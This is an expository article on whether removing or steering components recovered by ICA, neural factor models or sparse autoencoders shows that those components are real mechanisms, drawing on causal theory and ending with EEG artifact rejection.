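# Causal intervention as a test of whether a recovered component is a mechanism

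## Recovered components and what it means to intervene on them

Neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks record many signals at once, and a single signal usually mixes several processes. They therefore fit a statistical method that rewrites the recording as a sum of simpler parts, called components. In a causal intervention, they remove or stimulate one component and observe what changes. They often treat the change as evidence that the component is a real part of how the system works.

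Researchers intervene on recovered components in three main ways. In electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, they delete components found by independent component analysis (ICA). In animal experiments, they use light to stimulate neurons that carry large weights in a fitted factor. In language models, they switch off or amplify the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a few active features out of many thousands. In each case, the researcher changes something that an analysis defined. The conclusions that the result supports depend on how the analysis arrived at its components and on what the researcher physically altered.

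### The decomposition equation

The methods share a basic linear form, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, write as

x = As + ε

Here x is a list of M measurements from one moment: the voltages at M electrodes, the firing rates of M neurons, or the M numbers (activations) that one layer of a language model passes to the next. The list s holds the values of K components at that moment. A is a table of weights with M rows and K columns, and ε is the error, the part of the measurements that the components leave out. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the component values, plus error.

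A decomposition is a fitted rule of this kind. Each of its components is a column of A together with the entry of s that multiplies that column. Usually the analyst has only x and must estimate both A and s, but many pairs of A and s produce the same x. For any invertible K-by-K matrix R, AR⁻¹ and Rs have the same product as A and s. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the analyst has to impose assumptions, and that different assumptions generally give different factorisations of the same data.

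### Filters and patterns

Each component has two sets of weights, a pattern and a filter. The pattern is the component's column of A, which gives the strength and sign with which the component adds to each channel. The analyst uses the filter to estimate the component's value from the data as a weighted sum of the channels. With one filter in each column of W, the estimates are ŝ = Wᵀx.

The filter and the pattern can have different weights, as a small example from Haufe and colleagues shows. One channel records a brain signal s plus a strong heartbeat d, and another records the heartbeat alone, so x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. The brain signal appears only in the first channel, so its pattern is (1, 0). Its filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second channel from the first cancels the heartbeat. The filter weights both channels equally strongly, so reading it as a map of the signal would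 wrongly place the signal in the second channel as well as the first.

The difference between the filter and the pattern matters when an analyst wants to change the signal rather than just read it. Subtracting s along the pattern (1, 0) deletes it correctly and leaves d in both channels. If the analyst instead removes the part of the data that lies along the filter direction (1, −1), both channels hold d + s/2. The filter then reads zero, but half the signal is still in the first channel and the other half has moved into the second, which had none before. Adding along the filter direction causes a similar error. Adding α(1, 0) to the data raises the brain signal by α, whereas adding α(1, −1) raises it by 2α and also lowers the heartbeat by α.

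The formula A = ΣₓWΣŝ⁻¹ converts linear filters W into patterns A, where Σₓ is the covariance of the channels and Σŝ is the covariance of the recovered components. Because WᵀA is the identity matrix, adding α times one pattern changes that component's reading by α and leaves every other reading unchanged. Filter and pattern are proportional only if the channels and the components are both uncorrelated, which is hardly ever true of real neuroimaging data. Haufe and colleagues remark that the correctness of the patterns depends entirely on the correctness of the decomposition that supplied the filters.

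The same distinction holds inside artificial networks. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, apply it to concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's activity meant to represent a human concept. Researchers commonly take such a vector from the weights of a classifier, but those weights deviate from the concept's direction to suppress unrelated signals. In an SAE, the encoder computes each feature's value and the decoder adds the feature back into the activations. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, therefore identify the encoder with the filter and the decoder with the pattern. The two coincide only if the decoder directions are all perpendicular to one another, which is impossible in an SAE with more features than dimensions. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder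 Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair, one encoder column and one decoder row, because they consider reading and writing "distinct operations".

### What each method optimises

ICA looks for components that are statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. In *Independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen (2013) states that the standard version recovers the true sources if they are independent and non-Gaussian and an invertible square matrix mixes them, which requires as many sources as channels. Most algorithms first transform the data so that the channels are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Any rotation keeps them uncorrelated, so correlations cannot single out one set of components. The algorithm then searches for the rotation whose components are least Gaussian. In *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, Forré (2026) explains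 that the method fails for purely Gaussian sources because a vector of independent, equally scaled Gaussian sources has the same distribution after any rotation. When the conditions hold, the answer is unique except for the order, sign and scale of the components and a constant shift. These results concern the distribution of the component values. Whether a component corresponds to anything real is a separate question for Hyvärinen, who complains that researchers often report components without any validation.

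Neural factor models describe activity that neurons share. *Flexible neural population dynamics govern the speed and stability of sensory encoding* uses factor analysis, which models the spike counts of a population as Gaussian with covariance LLᵀ + Ψ. The loading matrix L captures the shared variation, and the diagonal matrix Ψ captures the variation private to each neuron. The fit depends on L only through LLᵀ, so rotated loadings fit equally well. Other models add a rule for how the factors change over time. *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (2021) compares such models mainly by co-smoothing, in which a model predicts the firing of some neurons from the activity of others. Good prediction does not fully determine the factors. *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026) notes that two common kinds of model recover the underlying trajectory only in an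 arbitrarily rotated and scaled form. Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, add that a model can predict held-out neurons almost optimally and still contain dynamics that are absent from the process that generated the data.

A decoder is a filter that an analyst fits for a narrower purpose, to predict a label such as the stimulus an animal saw or the choice it made. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes how a decoder can give weight to sources with no relevant signal because they help cancel correlated noise, as the second channel does in the heartbeat example. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) caution that we generally cannot interpret decoders as models of how the brain processes information.

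SAEs start from the superposition hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using few at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the reconstruction as x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ plus a constant, where zⱼ is the value of feature j and dⱼ is its decoder direction. Most of the zⱼ are zero on any given input. The standard training loss is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature values, and λ sets how much accuracy the training gives up for sparsity. Some variants drop the second term and limit the number of active features directly. Researchers then assume that good reconstruction and sparsity together will align the learned directions with the model's real features, a premise that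 Korznikov and colleagues state explicitly.

None of these objectives contains a term for what the system does with a component. Suppose we fit an SAE to a middle layer of a language model reading a fixed text, then rewire all the later layers to ignore one feature. The middle layer's activations stay exactly the same, because later layers do not feed back into earlier ones on the same text. The standard training loss is therefore unchanged, and the SAE recovers the same feature. The argument is less exact for a brain, where feedback is everywhere, but independence and shared variance are also properties of the recorded activity alone. A decoder of behaviour comes closest to an exception, because the system produced its label, but a signal can predict a choice without helping to cause it. Fel and colleagues similarly distinguish the information that a representation encodes from the information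 that the model uses. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, and an analyst may be able to decode it, even though the score does not depend on it at all.

### Mechanism, ablation and steering

Here, a mechanism is a part that the system normally uses to produce the behaviour in question. A component is the product of a fit, and the fit does not test whether the component is a mechanism. The component might match a mechanism well, but it might also blend two mechanisms, capture only part of one, or track a by-product that affects nothing downstream.

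Two operations, both applied while the system runs, are meant to decide among these possibilities. Ablation sets a component to zero, or to a reference value such as its average. Liu and Deng ablate an SAE feature by setting its value zᵢ to zero and holding the rest of the forward pass fixed, which amounts to subtracting zᵢ times the feature's decoder row from the activations. Steering adds a chosen multiple of the component's pattern to the activations. Zeroing a feature has no effect on an input where the feature is already inactive, so ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on a contribution that is present. Steering can add the feature's direction to the activations on any input, including inputs on which the model would never have activated the feature.

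Steering an SAE feature is also less selective than the linear case suggests. Linear patterns and filters can be matched so that adding one pattern changes only one filter's reading. This is impossible for an SAE with more features than the activations have dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues describe an SAE with 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model whose activations at the layer in question have 2,304 dimensions. The matrix of encoder responses to decoder directions has 73,728 rows and columns but a rank of at most 2,304, so it cannot be the identity matrix. Adding one decoder direction will therefore shift the inputs to other encoder units too, and the SAE's thresholds may or may not stop that shift from changing the feature activations.

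### Three kinds of operation

The phrase "intervening on a component" covers operations that differ in what they touch.

| Practice | What the researcher changes | Who or what defined it | What the researcher measures afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting ICA components | Numbers in a finished recording | ICA, fitted to the recording; the analyst picks which components to delete | Properties of the edited recording, such as the estimated activity of a brain area |
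| Optogenetic stimulation guided by a factor | The firing of selected neurons in a living brain | A fitted model defines the factor and ranks the neurons; the neurons exist without it | Later neural activity, often projected onto the same factor, and sometimes behaviour |
| Ablating or steering an SAE feature | The activations of a running model, along the feature's decoder direction | SAE training fixes the direction; a person or another model supplies its label | Later activations and the model's output, such as next-token scores |

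ICA rejection edits a recording after the brain activity has occurred. The analyst sets some component values to zero and multiplies back through the patterns, a step that Hipp and Siegel (2015), in *Accounting for Linear Transformations of EEG and MEG Data in Source Analysis*, express as a single linear transformation of the sensor data. Deleting an eye-blink component, for example, does not change the blink or the brain activity that followed it. The edit can alter conclusions drawn from the recording, but no neural or behavioural event can depend on it. It is not an ablation by the definition above, because the system is no longer running.

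Optogenetics changes the brain by acting on neurons, not directly on a recovered component. Experimenters make neurons produce light-sensitive proteins and then activate them with light, and holographic versions of the technique target individually chosen cells. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, fitted a model of neural dynamics to recordings from the mouse hypothalamus. They stimulated five neurons at a time, chosen because they contributed most strongly to one of the model's dimensions and responded reliably to light, and measured the population's activity projected onto that dimension. Stimulating five cells is different from moving the population's activity along the dimension, which involves many more cells. The projection will rise during stimulation because the five cells have large weights in it, and a different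 handful of cells could produce the same rise. Activity after the light goes off, and in cells that the light did not target, is more informative because the weights do not determine it in advance. Light meant for one neuron can also activate its neighbours, as Triplett, Bäumler and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fast photostimulus optimization for holographic control of neural ensemble activity in vivo*.

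A researcher editing an SAE feature has control that an optogenetic experimenter lacks. The researcher can change the running model along the feature's decoder direction, exact to within rounding error, and measure everything the model does afterwards. But an exact edit does not automatically meet causal theory's formal conditions for an intervention on a variable. The decoder direction comes from SAE training, which optimizes for reconstruction and sparsity. A researcher could edit along a random direction just as precisely, and that might well change the output too.

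## Causal theory: when changing a component counts as a test

A researcher can change a component precisely and still learn little about whether the system uses it. Causal theory gives conditions under which a manipulation is informative. Those conditions apply to a set of variables chosen beforehand, and for recovered components, that set comes mostly from a fitting algorithm.

### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

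Manipulability theories hold that X causes Y if changing X is a way to change Y. Traditional versions explained "changing X" as a free human action, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* argues that this notion cannot play so central a role. Later versions replaced it with an intervention, which can be any process of the right kind, whether or not a person carries it out. In the best-known account, *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward counts X as a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables V, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution when we hold every other variable in V fixed at some value.

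Woodward requires four things of an intervention I on X with respect to Y:

1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch: at some settings of I, the value of X depends on I alone and no longer on X's usual causes.
3. I affects Y, if at all, only through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

A barometer needle falls before a storm, so the two are correlated in ordinary records. Pushing the needle down by hand stops the air pressure from controlling its position, and no storm follows. Lowering the air pressure would move the needle and might cause a storm, but it violates the third condition, because the pressure affects the storm without acting through the needle.

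Ablation meets the second condition, since the component goes to zero whatever the input was. Steering does not, because adding α to a component with value z gives z + α, which still depends on z. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference algebraically. When we set the same variable twice, the second setting cancels the first, so setting a component to 2 and then to 3 leaves it at 3, whereas adding 2 and then 3 adds 5. Steering therefore belongs to a broader class of operations that modify a variable's existing mechanism instead of replacing it. It can still be informative, but the result describes a shift from the component's existing value.

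The fourth condition is easy to meet in software, where a researcher can run the same input with and without the edit. In animal experiments, the researcher has to randomise which trials receive the light. Most of the difficulties with recovered components come from the third condition.

### Ambiguous interventions

Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004) used total cholesterol, which includes both LDL and HDL cholesterol, to illustrate what they call an ambiguous manipulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of LDL raises a person's risk of heart disease by 2 and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Raising total cholesterol by 10 then raises the risk by 20 if the increase is all LDL, lowers it by 10 if it is all HDL, and raises it by 5 if it is split evenly. The manipulation is ambiguous because its effect on risk depends on how much of each kind of cholesterol is added. Spirtes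 and Scheines suggest that such ambiguity may help explain why some experiments disagree with observational studies or fail to replicate.

In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong argues that an intervention is well defined only if researchers have a clear account of the effect they are looking for and the intervention is a suitable way to find it. By this standard, an instruction to change total cholesterol is not well defined until somebody specifies how to change it.

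A component's reading is a weighted sum too, ŝ = wᵀx, where w is its filter. To raise the reading by Δ, a researcher can add any change δ to the data for which wᵀδ = Δ. With M channels, this leaves M − 1 degrees of freedom in choosing δ. In the heartbeat example, where the filter was (1, −1), adding either (1, 0) or (0, −1) raises the reading by 1. The first change adds brain signal to the first channel, while the second removes heartbeat from the second channel without changing the brain signal.

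An update rule specifies how to change the data or activations so that a component takes a requested value. Subtracting along the pattern is one such rule. Without the rule, "we set the component to zero" does not fully describe an experiment, unless everything downstream depends on the data only through that component's reading. In that case, every way of producing a given reading has the same effect. The analyst would need evidence that this condition holds, because a fitted filter does not guarantee it.

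### Fat-handed interventions

Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it changes its target and also affects the outcome by another route. In the heartbeat example, adding along the filter direction both raised the brain signal and lowered the heartbeat, so it was fat-handed if heartbeat affects the outcome.

Some interventions are fat-handed because the target is made of the other things that change. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed that a part belongs to the mechanism for a phenomenon if intervening on the part changes the phenomenon and intervening on the phenomenon changes the part, a condition called mutual manipulability. According to *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, critics object that a whole and its part cannot vary independently in the way an ideal intervention requires. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner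 and Gebharter argue that combining Craver's account with Woodward's theory implies that either nothing is ever a working part of anything or being a part is a form of causing. They amend Woodward's theory to avoid both results, but the amended version leaves no way to get empirical evidence of parthood. They therefore propose treating fat-handedness, together with mutual manipulability, as indirect evidence that something is a part.

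A neural factor's estimated value is a weighted sum of neurons' activity, so nobody can change it while holding all the neurons fixed. If the variable set V contains both the estimate and every neuron that enters it, Woodward's test for a direct cause cannot be applied. An experimenter who stimulates five neurons intervenes clearly on those neurons but only ambiguously on the factor.

### Which variables to intervene on

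In *The problem of variable choice* (2016), Woodward looks for criteria for choosing variables, assuming that some choices are better than others. The choice matters because many methods of causal inference reach different conclusions about the same system when researchers describe it with different variables. He favours variables that are well-defined targets for intervention, have unambiguous effects when changed, and can be set independently of one another. Total cholesterol does badly on the second criterion, and a list of variables that includes both a factor and all its neurons does badly on the third.

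Variables can also be too fine or too coarse. Geiger and colleagues recall the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It is misleading to say that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. A component that responds only to crimson could pass an ablation test on crimson targets and still be a poor explanation of what the bird responds to.

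A deeper difficulty is that two sets of variables can describe one system equally well. The title of Eberhardt (2016), *Green and grue causal variables*, alludes to Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Grue looks artificial to us, but a speaker who starts from "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define green. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* gives a causal version of the puzzle, a system with two equivalent descriptions whose variables translate into each other non-trivially. Eberhardt extends the result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. He then examines how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can help choose between the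 descriptions.

A component analysis faces the linear version of this problem, because whether an intervention changes one variable or two depends on the choice of axes. Let s₁ and s₂ be two sources, and define r₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and r₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, which describe the same point along rotated axes. Changing r₁ while holding r₂ fixed changes both s₁ and s₂, and changing s₁ while holding s₂ fixed changes both r₁ and r₂.

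### What a nonzero effect establishes

Let F be some output of the system, such as the score of a particular next word, and let x be the list of activations at the place where the researcher intervenes. Steering adds α times a direction d. For a small α, calculus gives

F(x + αd) ≈ F(x) + α d·∇F(x)

The gradient ∇F(x) lists how fast the output changes with each activation, and d·∇F(x) measures how much d points in the gradient's direction. To first order, the part of d perpendicular to the gradient has no effect on the output. A nonzero effect therefore shows only that d is not perpendicular to the gradient at x. Most of d could still be irrelevant to the output. This possibility underlies what researchers who patch subspaces call an interpretability illusion.

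Very few directions fail this test. The directions perpendicular to a nonzero gradient form a subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole space, so a random direction has zero probability of lying in it. The squared cosine between a random direction and the gradient averages 1/M in M dimensions. In the 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B, the typical cosine is about 1/48, so a random edit typically has about 2% of the first-order effect of an equally large edit along the gradient. A researcher can make up the difference by raising α, as long as the approximation holds. The size of an effect is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the same edit along random directions.

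Ablation sets α = −z, where z is the component's current value, so its first-order effect is −z d·∇F(x). The size of this effect is the product of the component's strength and the output's sensitivity to its direction. Both factors depend on the decomposition, since z comes from the analyst's filter and d from the analyst's pattern. A poorly chosen component can therefore still have a large z and a large effect.

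### The rotated-axes example

Suppose the true sources are s = (2, 0) and the output is 3s₁ = 6, so s₂ has no effect on the output. A decomposition recovers axes rotated by 45 degrees, and the analyst's components are r₁ and r₂ as defined above, both equal to √2. The first contributes (1, 1) to the state and the second contributes (1, −1). These sum to (2, 0), so the reconstruction is perfect.

| What the analyst removes | s₁ afterwards | s₂ afterwards | Output |
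|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Recovered component r₁ | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Recovered component r₂ | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| True source s₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True source s₂ | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Removing either recovered component halves the output. The analyst would naturally report two equal contributors, although only s₁ matters. The gradient formula gives exactly the same answer because the output is linear. The gradient is (3, 0) and its dot product with either rotated axis is 3/√2, so removing a component of length √2 along that axis lowers the output by 3.

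Removing either component also moves s₂ from 0 to −1 or +1. Suppose another part of the system computes s₂², which then rises from 0 to 1. An analyst would conclude that both components normally suppress s₂², even though the edit itself produced the change.

A smaller error in the axes distorts the results less. If the axes are rotated by θ, removing the component nearer to s₁ lowers the output by 6cos²θ and removing the other lowers it by 6sin²θ. At 20 degrees these are about 5.3 and 0.7, and each removal displaces s₂ by about 0.64. The analyst would rank the components sensibly but still credit the second with an effect it has only because the axes are tilted.

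For a linear output, the analyst can find the error by intervening more, but only up to a point. The two equal effects together give the whole gradient, which points along s₁. But that gradient is specific to the output measured. If the analyst had measured s₁ + s₂ instead, the gradient would have pointed along r₁, and the rotated axes would have looked like the natural ones. These interventions find the direction to which a chosen output is sensitive, which need not match a source that the system keeps separate for its other computations.

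### Whether manipulation shows that something is real

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that scientists have the best possible reason to believe in an entity when they can use it as a tool to investigate something else. He put the point more bluntly after hearing that physicists had sprayed a metal ball with positrons: "if you can spray them then they are real". His main example was an apparatus that fires polarised electrons at a target to study the weak force. Its designers relied on the causal properties of electrons to make it work.

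Constructive empiricists, who follow Bas van Fraassen, reply that laboratory success is a reason to accept that a theory fits what we observe, and that we can accept this without believing in the unobservable things the theory describes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) summarises this view. The history of chemistry gives the reply some support. Joseph Priestley could produce a gas at will and keep a mouse alive in it for longer than in ordinary air. He described the gas as air without phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. The gas was real, and we now call it oxygen, but his success with it did not show that his description was correct.

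For recovered components, the question is whether the description is right, since the direction d exists, as does every other direction in the same space, and researchers can add any of them. In the example above, r₁ is as easy to manipulate as s₁ and its effects are as predictable. Hacking's standard is more demanding than the slogan, because it requires scientists to understand the entity's causal powers well enough to build other experiments on them. A component that reliably served as an instrument in new settings would have a better claim to being a mechanism than one that changed an output once.

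### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction formally defines when a high-level variable may stand for many low-level states. It starts with a low-level causal model, such as a neural network with all its activations, and a high-level one, such as a short algorithm with a few variables. An alignment assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and a rule for translating the group's state into a high-level value. Low-level variables outside every group are left out of the high-level model.

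The high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level one if two procedures always agree. In the first, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the resulting state. In the second, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and let that run. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I))

Here Solve gives the state a model settles into, and M_I is the low-level model M under intervention I. The map τ translates states of M into states of the high-level model M*, and ω translates interventions on M into interventions on M*.

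Geiger and colleagues' main illustration is a task with four shapes, in which the answer is true if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. A natural algorithm computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair match, so the answer is false. For a second input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair do not match. An interchange intervention takes the activations aligned with "the first pair match" from the network's run on the second input and copies them into its run on the first. The same change in the algorithm means that neither pair counts as matching, so its answer becomes true, and the network's answer should also change if it implements the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement the algorithm and checked in code that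 the two agreed on all 81 possible inputs, on every pairing of an input with one source of copied values, and on every combination with two sources. For trained networks, where agreement is rarely perfect, researchers report the proportion of interchanges on which the network and the algorithm agree.

An interchange is a sharper test of the rotated components than removal was. With (2, 0) as the base state and (0, 2) as the source, copying s₁ from the source changes the output from 6 to 0, which is the source's output. Copying r₁ leaves the output at 6, because r₁ equals √2 in both states. This refutes the claim that the output depends only on r₁.

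It does not refute the claim that r₁ and r₂ are joint causes. The equation F = 3(r₁ + r₂)/√2 is true in every state, so a causal model with both rotated variables will pass every interchange test. Geiger and colleagues prove more generally that any one-to-one translation of a causal model's states gives another model that is exactly consistent with it. One of their examples is a small network whose two middle variables hold a pair of binary inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Rotating the coordinates back gives a simpler account of the same network, and both accounts are correct. In our example, s₁ stands out because it allows a shorter model, with one variable where the rotated axes need two. Eberhardt examines this kind of appeal to simplicity, and it depends on which outputs the model has to cover.

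Geiger and colleagues also use the algebra of interventions to define modular features. Features are modular if they are a one-to-one translation of the activations, if setting two different features gives the same result in either order, and if setting a feature a second time overrides the first setting. Overlapping directions can break the rule about order. Suppose two unit-length directions have an inner product of 0.5, the analyst reads each component by projecting onto its own direction, and both readings are 2. Setting the first to zero by subtracting along its direction lowers the second to 1. Setting the second to zero then moves the first to −0.5. In the opposite order, the second component ends at −0.5 and the first at 0. An SAE with more features than dimensions also fails to be one-to-one, because many different lists of feature values decode to the same activations. SAE features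 may still be useful, but experiments must establish whether they are separate. Geiger and colleagues call the usefulness of any particular decomposition an empirical hypothesis.

An abstraction also holds only relative to a set of inputs. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example of an algorithm that qualifies as an abstraction on one set of inputs but leads to a wrong prediction on a new one. A commenter replies that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. That seems right, so a claim about a component should state the inputs on which researchers tested it.

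### The triviality objection

The definition of causal abstraction places no limit on how complicated the translation may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes the unrestricted notion empty. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that the interventions use only values that some input can produce. The assumptions are:

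- The possible inputs are countable.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends largely on the second assumption, that the activations preserve every difference between inputs. When they do, a complicated enough translation can treat each state as a label for the whole input and rearrange the labels to match any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe this construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

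Their experiments show that ordinary training can find such translations, even for networks that cannot do the task. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The next word should be "Juana". Sutter and colleagues aligned Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters with a simple algorithm for choosing the name. Only the larger models had learned the task, but with a flexible non-linear translation, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. On the matching-pairs task, accuracy with the most complex translations exceeded 80% on random networks. By contrast, with linear translations, accuracy on the name task rose during training roughly as the largest model's own performance did.

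One remedy is therefore to allow only linear translations, if there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Another is to report accuracy together with the translation's complexity. A third is to test the translation on new material; the learned translation failed when the training and test sentences used different names. None of these remedies is conclusive. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that their results favour linear representation. Their linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the answer.

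The components in ICA, factor analysis and SAEs add to the data linearly, so the most extreme form of the objection does not apply to them. Sutter and colleagues also trained their translations to make the interventions succeed, whereas ICA and standard SAE training never use the effect of an intervention. A successful intervention on one of these components is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the fit, unless researchers try thousands of features and report the few that worked. But the linear restriction does not solve the rotation problem, since a rotation is linear. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask more generally whether interpretability's criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a fixed behaviour, and Sutter and colleagues cite their work as showing that many algorithms can align with the same network.

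### Stating what an intervention identifies

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state in advance what an experiment could show. For each claim, researchers should specify the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the class of interventions, and the equivalence class (the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish). In the rotated-axes example, the estimand might be the change in output when we remove r₁ along its pattern on this input. The experiment identifies that quantity exactly, as −3. The same experiment cannot determine which variables the system uses, because it leaves the rotated and original accounts in the same equivalence class.

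Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them will not show which is magnetised, but a magnet will. In the same way, new kinds of intervention can split an equivalence class that earlier ones could not. If a steering vector reliably makes a model refuse requests, Joshi and colleagues accept that researchers have found a control handle. Claiming that the model has an internal refusal variable requires more evidence, such as transfer to other inputs, effects confined to the intended behaviour, and sensible results when researchers combine the edit with others.

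Loose wording makes the gap easy to miss. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the wording of each with the type of evidence behind it. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without meaning anything causal, so it is a better measure of ambiguity in the literature than of error.

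Lin and Liu (2026) make a similar case in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They borrow from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state the assumptions that allow them to infer it. They argue that interpretability researchers often report a measure of success instead, which for SAE steering is a change in behaviour. In their view, this change shows that a feature is causally relevant, but not that the SAE found the model's own basis or that the feature is a single indivisible unit.

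Their survey evidence is weaker than their argument. One coder examined ten selected papers and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again recorded none, but they worked from abstracts and details such as the title and venue, which are weak evidence of whether the main text has such a section. The coders judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers substituted a success measure for an assumption, depending on how disagreements were resolved.

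Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them or state what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For an ablated component, the assumptions would include that its axis is not a rotated mixture, and the author would have to say what result could reveal such a mixture. The forum essay *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* would also have authors disclose the labelling process, because it expects reproducing the labels to matter more than reproducing the code.

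Some researchers would rather judge interpretability by whether it helps with a practical task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task predicts success elsewhere only if the evidence has ruled out explanations that would work on the first task and fail on the second. Researchers need that evidence to predict what the model will do on other inputs or after other edits, but not to control it on a fixed set of inputs.

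## Editing the recording: removing independent components from EEG

A blink typically adds more than 200 microvolts (µV) to the signal at the front of the head, whereas the brain responses researchers look for are often only a few microvolts. Many researchers therefore use ICA to remove blinks before further analysis. Zhang, Garrett and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of artifact correction and rejection in event-related potential research*, found at least 18 papers that used a version of this approach in the first ten issues of one journal's 2023 volume. A brain response often looks clearer after the removal, but this doesn't establish that the deleted component was a real source or that the remaining signal comes from the brain, because the procedure can produce a clearer response in other ways.

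### From the fit to the cleaned recording

*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends removing faulty channels and stretches with large, irregular artifacts, such as movement spikes, before fitting ICA, because a few extreme values can dominate the fit. Analysts also commonly filter out slow drifts below 0.5 to 1 Hz, which worsen the separation. They can fit ICA to a filtered copy and apply the result to the unfiltered recording. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* uses this method but cautions that some of the eye signal may lie below 1 Hz, where the fit could miss it.

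The fit gives each component a pattern, a filter and a time course. A person or a program then decides which components are artifacts. A blink component usually has a pattern concentrated at the front of the head and a time course that follows the electrodes near the eyes. *ICLabel* (2019) describes a widely used classifier that gives each component a probability of being brain, muscle, eye, heart, line noise, channel noise or "other". Hundreds of contributors labeled its training examples. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* advises analysts to use such a classifier to aid expert inspection, not replace it.

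These labels depend on what a component looks like, and a mixture of signals can look like its largest one. The "other" class in *ICLabel* includes components that contain several signals ICA could not separate well. *AutocleanEEG ICVision* (2025), which classifies components with a vision-language model, also had a class for ambiguous signals, but the model never used it, probably because it put those components into neighbouring artifact classes. A confident label is therefore weak evidence that a component contains only one kind of signal.

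Once the analyst has chosen the artifacts, Hipp and Siegel write the rest of the procedure as

x̃ = A I_mod A⁻¹ x

Here x̃ is the cleaned version of the recording x, A⁻¹ holds the filters and A holds the patterns. I_mod is an identity matrix whose diagonal entries for the rejected components are changed from one to zero, so it sets those components' values to zero. If the analyst rejects only one component, with pattern a and filter w, the formula reduces to x̃ = x − a(wᵀx).

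Rejecting a blink component applies the same matrix at every moment, so it changes the whole recording, including the long stretches when the person does not blink.

### Altered sources or altered sensors

Researchers often use cleaned EEG to estimate where in the brain a signal arose. This requires a leadfield, a physical model of how strongly each possible source would register at each electrode. If Q holds the activity of all the sources and L is the leadfield, the recording is X = LQ. Multiplying the recording by the cleaning matrix, C = A I_mod A⁻¹, gives CX = CLQ.

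Hipp and Siegel point out that this product has two readings. The grouping (CL)Q describes altered sensors, which cannot detect the artifacts, recording all the original sources, including muscles and eyes. The form LQ̃ describes the ordinary sensors recording an altered set of sources, Q̃, that lacks the artifacts. The algebra allows both readings, so the analyst has to choose according to the purpose of the edit.

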